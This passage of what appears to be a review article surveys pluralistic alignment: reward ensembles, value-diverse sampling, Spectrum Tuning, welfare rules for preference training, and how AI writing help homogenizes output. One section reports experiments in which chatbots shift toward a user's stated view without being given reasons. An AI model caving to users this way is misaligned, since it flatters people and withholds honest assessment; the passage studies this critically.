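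A small ensemble is enough even for a very large population. If someone could pick k people at random and copy their reward functions, the expected squared error for any pair of responses would be p*(1 − p*)/k, where p* is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so for a population of any size there is an ensemble of 25 functions with an average squared error of 0.01 or less. The proof doesn't provide a way to find it, because nobody can observe people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares.

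Another of their theorems concerns extreme reward functions, which disagree with people far more often than necessary. A developer can remove functions whose rate of disagreement is more than β times the lowest possible rate (plus a margin), but this may add up to 1/(β − 1) to the root-mean-square error. At β = 5, that is 25 percentage points. In the datasets they used, an average of 63 to 84 percent of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best function would disagree with people at least 16 percent of the time. At β = 5, a function would have to disagree more than 80 percent of the time to count as extreme. The theorem is therefore too weak to keep out most views people would find alarming.

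The researchers build an ensemble by training one reward model at a time on what the earlier ones got wrong. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer y₁, and the first model also ranks y₁ higher. The ensemble then puts support for y₁ at 100 percent, which is 30 points too high, so training pushes the next model toward y₂. After each addition, the researchers refit the ensemble's weights, ideally reaching 0.7 and 0.3 in this example. The method needs the actual vote shares, but many developers reduce them to a majority label before training.

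The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair, and the gains tapered off at around six. That is a low bar, because a single Bradley–Terry model that gives y₁ a 70 percent chance of winning also matches a 70–30 vote. The ensemble's advantage would come from using each reward function to train a separate language model, so that training doesn't amplify a single reward gap. The researchers did not train those language models. They used every reward function to rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but the rankings would also differ if some of the functions were partly noise.

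### One ensemble, several uses

If a language model were trained for each reward function, one ensemble could serve all three kinds of pluralism. For distributional use, the system would pick a model at random according to the weights. For steerable use, it would pick the model that best fits the user's stated preference. For Overton use, it would query every model and present or combine the answers. The ensemble would then also serve as a portfolio, and Halpern and colleagues prefer a small one partly because they worry that extreme personalization creates echo chambers.

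But a calibrated ensemble lacks a portfolio's guarantee that everyone has a suitable model. Consider four functions that rank the street plans as follows.

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0.35 |

This ensemble is perfectly calibrated because its weights match the residents' pairwise preferences: 0.5 for A over B, 0.65 for A over C and 0.8 for B over C. Yet half the weight is on models that rank A first and the other half is on models that rank B first. A supporter of C would therefore find no suitable model, and a system that drew models at random would never recommend C.

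Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't ensure the right shares of first choices, and that no method can recover those shares from pairwise data alone. This is another reason to let annotators choose among more than two responses. The researchers also say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer may be better than trying to reflect the population.

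### Annotators can only choose among the responses they see

Annotators' votes reveal a disagreement only if the candidate responses differ on the point at issue. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, annotators of both kinds will choose on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and the data won't show the difference no matter how many annotators are added. If a model writes a religious reply 2 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of four-response sets will contain one.

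Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected some of these responses to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress individual autonomy. People's preferences varied widely on both dimensions within every country.

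When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of participants had preferences in the range that the models covered. Models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Sampling with more randomness didn't reliably widen the range, because the responses often expressed the same values in different words.

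Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They implement it by asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values in a single output. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15 to 60 percent, and with at least one survival response from 30 to 53 percent, although they named neither in the instruction.

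They then tested whether models could learn each of the four values from such data. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always picked the response closer to one value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals about as often as chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models, while those trained on negatively correlated samples won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

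The test isolates the effect of the candidates well, but it makes learning look easier than it would be with people. The simulated annotators judged the candidates by only one value, while real annotators also weigh accuracy, tone and length. A model told to represent diverse values may also write traditional advice that few traditional people would recognize as their own.

The researchers used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of them. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, enough to help with learning individual profiles. The most valuable part for estimating proportions is a set of 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. If a population is evenly divided,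 the standard error of a vote share is 16 percentage points with ten annotators and 25 with four, the average number in one of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used. Most preference datasets have only one annotator per prompt, so they provide no vote share for a model to match.

### Training on people's answers

Sorensen and colleagues found that released models were worse than base models at predicting individuals' answers, and then developed a method called *Spectrum Tuning*. It trains a model on many samples from the same source so that the model learns the proportions from them, without a reward function or a stated target.

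The training and test data, called Spectrum Suite, cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks use individual people's survey answers or ratings of chatbot responses. Others use collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, or random draws from a numerical distribution. Each training example describes the task, then gives several outputs in random order, along with any inputs they need, such as survey questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs, in one pass through the data.

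Predicting samples teaches proportions because of how the loss works. If 70 percent of people answer yes and the model gives yes a probability of m, the average loss is

−0.7 log m − 0.3 log(1 − m),

which is lowest at m = 0.7. Always predicting the majority's answer is heavily penalized. For the first output, the model has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability the way the population does. For later ones, it can use the earlier answers to work out what this particular person or source is like.

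In principle, a well-calibrated model can serve individuals and still match a population. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, one that says yes 80 percent of the time and one that says yes 20 percent of the time. The model predicts 50 percent for a stranger and moves toward 80 or 20 percent as it receives more of that person's answers. The average prediction across everyone is still 50 percent.

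The table gives averages over models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, tested on tasks from sources they had not seen in training. The loss is for predicting multiple-choice answers from earlier answers, and is given relative to Spectrum Tuning's loss. The last two columns show how many distinct valid answers the models gave in 100 attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check.

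| Version | Loss | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution | Distinct valid answers, description only | Distinct valid answers, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the base model | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

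Spectrum Tuning improves greatly on ordinary instruction-tuned models, but it matches distributions only modestly better than base models do. It did better in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. Its greater advantage over base models is that the tuned models can follow a description. Given a question without examples, they put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, while base models put only about half there.

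In the last row of the table, starting from an instruction-tuned model gave the same divergence as starting from a base model, so ordinary post-training had not destroyed whatever the model needs to match a population. Dierking and colleagues restored steerability with a little extra training, which also suggests that narrowing isn't permanent.

Spectrum Tuning doesn't yet produce a good assistant, though. The tuned models do about as well as base models on general tests of ability, and worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. In human evaluations of responses to open-ended requests, a tuned Gemma model gave more distinct valid answers than the alternatives on one set of prompts. On another, it did no better than a base model given a few examples, and it often failed to meet requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that giving the single best answer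 and covering a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

Sorensen's 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes a system built on Spectrum Tuning that predicts individuals' subjective judgments better than earlier methods. It also reports that short written *value profiles*, inferred from a person's past judgments, keep more than 70 percent of the predictive information in those judgments. Groups formed from the profiles predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. Such groups could give a developer a better basis for choosing which views a target should include.

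### When the user has already stated a view

A model that agrees with everyone, like the personalized system in the streets example, can match a population perfectly, but no one hears an objection. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this failure matters most. Distributional methods measure a model's answers across all users, but each user sees only the answers the model gives after hearing their own view. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to acknowledge that a contested view is one of several, to point out conflicts between views, and to change position only for good reasons.

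They tested this with two-turn conversations in which a user states a view and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of 100. Human coders judged that only 18 percent of Claude's changes of position and 11 percent of GPT-4o's were based on reasons. Newer models have since replaced both.

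The shift toward the user is the more reliable finding, although a third of the prompts contained broadly correct claims, so moving toward the user may have been right in those cases. The share of principled changes is low partly because the user in this test never gives the model a reason to change its mind. The coders also had to record doubtful cases as capitulation, so the measured share of principled changes is a lower bound rather than the upper bound reported in the paper.

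A more serious problem is that the paper reports an average combined score of 0.21 for Claude, when the average can't be higher than 0.116. A conversation scores above zero only if the model's second reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses. Only 11.6 percent of those replies did, and no score can exceed 1.

The argument doesn't depend on that score, and it identifies a real gap, since the tests of SDM, pairwise calibration and Spectrum Tuning didn't have users argue with the model. This gap is not a reason to abandon those methods, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that measures of the overall distribution remain necessary. A developer could also repeat those measures separately for users who have stated each view. If supporters of A hear almost only A and supporters of C hear almost only C, a match in the overall distribution is no evidence that the model presents other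 views to anyone.

Giving different users different answers is sometimes appropriate, as when a model gives a vegan user a vegan recipe. But a resident who mentions favoring plan C and asks which plan is best for the city is asking for an assessment, and a model that simply repeats their opinion may serve them poorly.

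## How should the worst-served users count against the average?

When a developer cannot give everyone what they want, improving a model for some users often makes it worse for others. To choose a compromise, the developer needs a *welfare function*, a rule that combines everyone's benefits into one number.

Let u_i be the benefit to group i on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_i the group's share of the population. *Average welfare* is Σ w_i u_i. *Worst-case welfare* is the smallest u_i. Between the two lies the *generalized mean*,

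M_ρ = (Σ_i w_i u_i^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which equals the average at ρ = 1 and approaches the worst case as ρ falls toward minus infinity. As ρ approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks systems for equally large groups by the product of their benefits. Economists call that product *Nash welfare*.

Suppose one system serves three equally large groups at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another serves each of them at 0.65.

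| Rule | System at 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | System at 0.65 each | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 0.70 | 0.65 | First |
| Geometric mean (ρ → 0) | 0.62 | 0.65 | Second |
| ρ = −1 | 0.54 | 0.65 | Second |
| ρ = −5 | 0.37 | 0.65 | Second |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.65 | Second |

The ranking changes at a ρ of about 0.32. The developer can't use data about the users to decide which side of that number to be on, but can compare what different values imply. A small gain for the group at 0.3 counts 3^(1−ρ) times as much as an equal gain for a group at 0.9. The two gains therefore count equally at ρ = 1, while the gain for the worse-off group counts about three times as much near ρ = 0, nine times at ρ = −1 and 729 times at ρ = −5.

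### Training for the worst-off group

Two methods from 2024 brought the worst-case rule into preference training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with ordinary RLHF, in which a single reward model is trained on pooled comparisons. That model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. The paper proves a minimum for how much each group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone. This minimum rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share. If 90 percent of annotators belong to one group and 10 percent to another, the minimum is nine times higher for the smaller group.

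If two groups want different things, any single model must fall short for at least one of them, including the single model that Chakraborty and colleagues' own method produces. The theorem they call an impossibility result is therefore a reason to expect a compromise, but it gives no special support to the worst-case one.

An experiment with movie reviews illustrates the problem. The majority wanted positive text of any length, while the minority wanted short text regardless of sentiment. Ordinary RLHF produced a model that wrote very positive text but didn't keep it short.

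MaxMin-RLHF first learns a reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, it uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting the groups' reward models. It then seeks the model π that maximizes

min_u E[r_u(x,y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward function of group u. One difficulty, explained earlier, is that comparisons do not fix the zero point of anyone's rewards, so they cannot show which group is worst off. The developer has to put the groups on a common scale by some other means.

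Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid reward models in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They tell the model which group a user belongs to and minimize the largest of the groups' DPO losses, giving more weight during training to groups with high current losses. DPO losses depend only on differences in implicit reward between responses, so the zero point of each group's reward scale doesn't matter.

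In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out a different problem with losses, which is that a high loss doesn't mean a model could serve the group better. If members of one group split evenly on every comparison, the group's loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a second group has a loss of 0.60 that training could reduce to 0.30. That reduction wouldn't improve the method's objective, because the first group's loss is larger and cannot be lowered.

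### Objections to the worst-case rule

The worst-case rule is also sensitive to the sampling error discussed earlier. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well, at 0.70, and the developer's estimate for each group has a standard error of 0.10. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.51, and a developer who retrains the model for that group is responding to sampling error.

The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. In the table, the poorly served third of the population forms a separate group. If the developer grouped the same people by age, and a third of each age group were poorly served, every group would average 0.70. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would then choose the first system over the one at 0.65, even though no individual's benefit had changed. Finer groups make such people harder to overlook, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that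 an estimate for people of a given age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer respondents than an estimate for the age group alone.

Even with perfect estimates and sensible groups, the worst-case rule puts no limit on how much everyone else may lose. It ranks a system that scores 0.31 for all three groups above one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, even though two groups each lose 0.59 and the third gains only 0.01. A generalized mean with ρ = −5 also weights the worst-off very heavily, but it ranks the unequal system higher, at 0.37 against 0.31.

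These objections are a better argument for a less extreme rule than for the plain average, which would accept a system that is useless to 5 percent of people if everyone else gained slightly. A developer can use a moderate ρ and pull the estimates for small groups toward the overall average. The developer could instead maximize the average subject to a minimum for each protected group, although someone still has to choose the groups and the minimum.

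### How much welfare do comparisons reveal?

Even the plain average is difficult to maximize when the developer has only comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility any allowed model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can end up with half the achievable average.

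They assume that each person gives every response a utility from 0 to 1 and chooses between responses by the Bradley–Terry model. A number β (unrelated to the KL penalty) says how consistently people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

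(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. More consistent choices make the problem worse because they carry less information about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. At β = 5, about 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but because every answer wins half its comparisons, no method can identify A from them. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick one with an average utility 2.5 times lower than A's. The average favors the minority's answer here, even with no special concern for the worst-off, because the minority cares so much more.

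Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible distortion guarantee. It is the language-model version of the maximal lotteries described earlier, and looks for a model whose responses no other allowed model's responses would beat in a vote. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and with such a limit it can grow exponentially.

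For example, suppose 97 percent of people value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3 percent value B at 1 and the rest at 0. If nearly every comparison involves C, the scores of A and B depend on how often they beat C. At β = 5, B beats C 3.6 percent of the time and A does 3.2 percent of the time, so RLHF scores B higher. If the reference model almost never writes C, and the limit keeps C rare, training can mainly shift probability between A and B. It shifts it toward B, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19.

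This example requires annotators to compare responses that differ greatly from those the reference model writes. Brodkey and colleagues describe a later result by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), who assume that both responses in each comparison come from the reference model and cap extreme reward scores. Under those conditions, RLHF's distortion is at most proportional to β, like NLHF's. Developers can therefore avoid the worst failures by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses.

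More egalitarian rules require more information from each person, because they may have to treat a divided population differently from an indifferent one, and one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues report in their review that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify all the types of people in the population. The developer can then optimize any welfare function.

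Standard reward learning also fails some of social choice theory's basic requirements for aggregation rules, including the requirement that adding near-duplicates of a response should not change the outcome. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer X to Y, and the developer adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X still wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Y wins 40 percent against X and all of them against the paraphrase, for an average of 70 percent, so the learned reward is higher for Y. This matters because language models produce many paraphrases of their most common answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must decide which responses count as similar.

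Reward learning can go against a unanimous preference. A reward model scores all responses with the same parameters. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can score one of two responses higher even when every annotator prefers the other, because the parameters fit other comparisons better.

### Comparing each group with its own best

NLHF's guarantee covers only the population's average, so a particular group can still be badly served. Brodkey and colleagues therefore compare each group's utility with the highest utility that any fixed distribution of responses could give that group. This removes the earlier problem with DPO losses, because a group that is hard to please also has a low benchmark.

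Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group. Groups may overlap, so a user can be both over 60 and a parent. GLHF draws that user's responses from a weighted mixture of the two groups' distributions and updates both after the user's comparison. Every group gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the population, plus an error term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. The error bound for a group with 1 percent of users is therefore about five times as large as for one with 25 percent. The number of groups has little effect on the bound.

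The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including the whole population, and averaged the worst group's distortion over many runs. The result was 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. The worst-served group therefore got about 93 percent of its best attainable utility with GLHF and 78 percent with NLHF. NLHF raised the population's average compared with random service but made several groups worse off.

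In a test with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing different personas, worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Both tests used only a handful of fixed options and involved no language model training. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. GLHF's advantage still makes sense, because it can serve different people different things and NLHF can't. When a developer can personalize, much of the conflict between the worst-served group and the average disappears.

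### Whose feedback should a developer collect?

A welfare function can also guide data collection. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts which of two responses each persona would prefer, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the predictions with real labels. The predictions are more accurate for some personas than others, so the developer must decide whose preferences to check.

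For persona i, let U_i be one minus the average squared error of its labels, counting a purchased label as free of error. The developer maximizes

Σ_i w_i (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

Apart from the added 0.5, this ranks allocations as the generalized mean does. The weights w_i let the developer favor a priority group, whose members count γ times as much as other personas. The value of buying a label is then roughly

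(expected reduction in error) · w_i · (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ−1).

With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error is worth about 2.5 times as much for a persona at 0.7 as for one at 0.9.

The expected error is calculated using three stronger models. If the first model gives a response a 90 percent chance of being preferred and the stronger models average 40 percent, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If the stronger models also average 90 percent, it is 0.09. Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) repeatedly acquires the label with the highest estimated value and updates that persona's U_i. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of labels, given the estimates. An early choice is never a mistake because each label affects only one persona, and further labels for that persona become less valuable as its U_i rises.

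The table gives label quality (U_i, in percent) for the Africa collection, one of four in the main tests, after the developer buys 20 percent of the labels. The priority group is a random tenth of the personas.

| Labels bought | All personas | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Where the stronger models disagree with each other | 87.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
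| WAPA, plain average (γ = 1, ρ = 1) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Good estimates of where the errors were helped the worst-served personas far more than the welfare rule did. Across the four collections, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 without a priority group raised label quality for these personas by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Maximizing the average already sends many labels to poorly predicted personas, because they have the most error to remove. A low ρ was more useful for limiting the side effects of favoring a priority group. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1, the priority group received more than a third of the budget. Lowering ρ to −5 raised label quality for the worst-served tenth by 1.16 to 1.54 points.

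Ding and colleagues also trained models on the resulting data with DPO. Using 20 percent of the real labels and WAPA with γ = 2 and ρ = −5, they got 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that all the real labels would have brought. The best competing method got 50 to 59 percent. The developer's priorities clearly changed whose labels were accurate, but in the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the welfare settings, no measure of the trained model's predictions for the training personas moved by more than 0.13 points.

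In a small test, 13 raters ranked models trained on different sets of labels by their written responses. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.31 for training on all the real labels and 2.75 for random selection, but training on all the real labels came first more often than WAPA (38 percent of the time, against 27 percent). The "real" preferences in these collections are synthetic, and the raters judged whether responses suited a written persona. Nobody has yet tested whether the method helps the people whose feedback a developer would buy.

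### Can competition protect the worst-served user?

In the discussion so far, a single developer has chosen the welfare rule. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a market where no provider needs to care about welfare. Each provider has its own goals, such as selling a drug, and commits to a way of conversing with users. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best.

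*Weak market alignment* requires a provider's utility to be a sum of separate terms, one for each user, and each user's utility to be a combination of the providers' terms for that user, with no negative weights. For example, a doctor may want drugs that are both effective and cheap, while one company cares only about effectiveness and another only about price. Neither company shares both goals, but the doctor's goals are a positive mix of theirs. *Strong market alignment* requires each provider's utility to be a combination of the users' utilities with no negative weights, so a provider may favor some users but never gains from harming one.

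If providers can personalize, the weak condition is enough. In every equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing its own behavior), each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that has the information all the relevant providers share. If the doctor were doing worse, either company could offer that doctor such an assistant. The doctor would then get greater effectiveness, a lower price, or both, so at least one company would gain from making the offer. Personalization matters because the offer changes nothing for other users.

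Without personalization, the same condition can leave everyone badly served. Suppose provider 1 earns 1/3 if user 1 makes the right decision and 2/3 if user 2 gives up on deciding, and provider 2 earns the same amounts with the users swapped. The users have the same goals and information, so anything a provider reveals informs both. Each provider earns 2/3 if both stay silent, but a provider that reveals everything earns only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium in which neither user learns anything. With personalization, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2.

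Strong market alignment restores a guarantee without personalization if providers can reveal everything they know. A user's shortfall is then at most 2ε/v, where ε is the error in describing providers' utilities as combinations of users' utilities, and v is the largest weight any aligned provider gives that user. More providers help the worst-served user because only the largest weight counts, so one provider that cares about a neglected user is enough.

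Collina and colleagues checked these conditions on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A group's utility from an answer was the share of its members who chose it. For groups defined by political ideology, the worst-served group's factor 1/v was about 7 with the best single model and above 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two more models typically reduced this factor by orders of magnitude because different models suited different groups. More models also improved the fit of the weak condition, though some groups, such as very conservative respondents, remained harder to match.

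Dividing people into more groups did not improve the bound for the market without personalization. As the number of groups rose from two to five, ε fell, but the worst group's 1/v grew faster. This is partly because of the setup, where a provider's utility is an average over the groups, so each group's weight tends to shrink as groups are added. If the number of providers doesn't grow too, there is also less chance that every group has one that suits it.

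These tests check whether the conditions roughly hold, but they don't show whether competition works, because the language models weren't competing. The tests also measured average errors, although the theorems require worst-case ones. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With 1/v = 7, even an ε of 0.05 allows a shortfall of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, the theorems assume that users can tell which provider serves them best, and a user who prefers the assistant that always agrees with them may choose badly.

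## Does AI assistance make users' own writing and ideas more alike?

Optimizing a model for each user separately is safe only if one user's answers don't affect anyone else, but they do when people use them in work that others read. Suppose 100 writers can use an assistant that makes each writer's stories 1 point better, in that writer's own judgment. It also makes each story a little more like the rest, which takes 0.02 points from each of the other 99 writers. Each writer does best by using it, because they gain 1 point while the total loss of 1.98 points falls on others. If all 100 use it, each gains 1 point and loses 1.98, so they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

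Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*. A developer who tested the assistant on one writer at a time would miss it, because switching the assistant off for one writer leaves the other 99 stories as alike as before.

### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings (such as how publishable a story seemed) by 9.0 percent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained little.

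The researchers then compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are about 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories by people working alone. Getting more ideas from the same model improved the stories but restored little of their variety. The design may have exaggerated the convergence, because all the ideas on a topic came from the same one-sentence prompt, which writers could not change.

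Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma because writers have a reason to use AI more even as stories become more alike. The study did not test this prediction, since each participant wrote only one story.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied suggestions that writers could insert directly into their text. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with the base model GPT-3 on another third, and with a version of InstructGPT on the rest. The average overlap between the key points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for solo essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

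InstructGPT raised the overlap between writers' texts by about 8 percent, while GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect, although each model supplied about a third of the text. The increase came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the writers' own sentences did not become more alike. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. But InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that preference training was responsible.

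### Does it matter who does the writing?

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, ran a much larger study with recent models. Participants either wrote short stories using three given words or proposed explanations for odd observations, such as stars vanishing one by one. The researchers defined diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen answers. If a share x of people use AI, the diversity is

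D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA,

where D_H is the average dissimilarity between two people working alone, D_A between two AI users, and D_HA between one of each.

According to this formula, the first people to use AI can make a population more varied. Suppose D_H is 1, D_A is 0.9 and D_HA is 1.1. Diversity rises to 1.03 when a third of people use AI, then falls to 0.9 when everyone does. It rises because early users contribute answers that nobody else was giving, and falls because later users mostly resemble the early ones. Several of the curves Nguyen and colleagues measured had this shape, so an experiment with few AI users could miss a loss of diversity that appears when more people use AI.

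When everyone used the same model, Qwen3-235B, diversity fell most if people copied its answers. It fell less if either the person or the model wrote a draft and the other finished it. If the model only supplied ideas and people did the writing, diversity ended slightly below the human-only level for stories, in line with Doshi and Hauser's result, but above that level for the explanations.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.4, participants could choose whether to accept help with the explanations. The table shows the results relative to a group that worked alone, whose scores are set to 1.

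| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The kind of help that most improved individuals' work and saved them the most time also reduced the group's variety the most, which is the conflict in the example of the 100 writers. Each condition had only 50 participants, so the 5 percent gain in diversity from help with ideas could be due to chance, but the main experiment also found a gain with a different model.

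Drawing suggestions at random from five models and many personas raised diversity in most settings. The personas did not describe the participants, so a developer may be able to preserve diversity across a group without knowing anyone's preferences.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested which stage of creative writing most needs a person. A different contributor handled each of the six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising a story. Stories made entirely by GPT-4 Turbo were rated more creative than stories made entirely by people (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but were far less diverse (0.19 against 0.53).

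Having a person do the planning in an otherwise automated chain raised diversity and kept creativity at the AI level. Having people do the revising also raised diversity but lowered creativity. Some of the variety in the human stories was undesirable. One draft was supposed to be about an AI but described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next contributor brought it back to the assignment by turning the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body.

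AI assistance can also leave both the individual and the group worse off. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write stories with ChatGPT 3.5. When the model did all the work and students only approved or rejected the result, the stories were less varied than under the two designs that gave students a creative role. Students were also less satisfied, and their stories were of lower quality than those of students who collaborated with the model throughout. The designs that gave students more to do did not take longer overall.

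Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players, who played better after AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews findings that writing styles are becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. Trends like these cover far more people than an experiment can, but don't by themselves show how much of the change AI caused.

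### What happens when models learn from their users?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens when people and models influence each other repeatedly. They represent a writing style as a probability distribution over features such as word choices and sentence structures. Author i has a current style p_i and a preferred style r_i, and uses a model with style q_i. After each round, the author's style becomes

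(1 − α_i) p_i + α_i [(1 − λ_i) r_i + λ_i q_i].

Here α_i is how quickly the author's style changes, and λ_i (unrelated to the KL penalty) is how strongly the author conforms to the model.

The researchers compare three arrangements. In the first, everyone shares a model that never changes. In the second, the shared model keeps learning from everyone's writing. In the third, each author has a personalized model, whose style after each round becomes

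β q_i + (1 − β)[ρ p_i + (1 − ρ) p̄],

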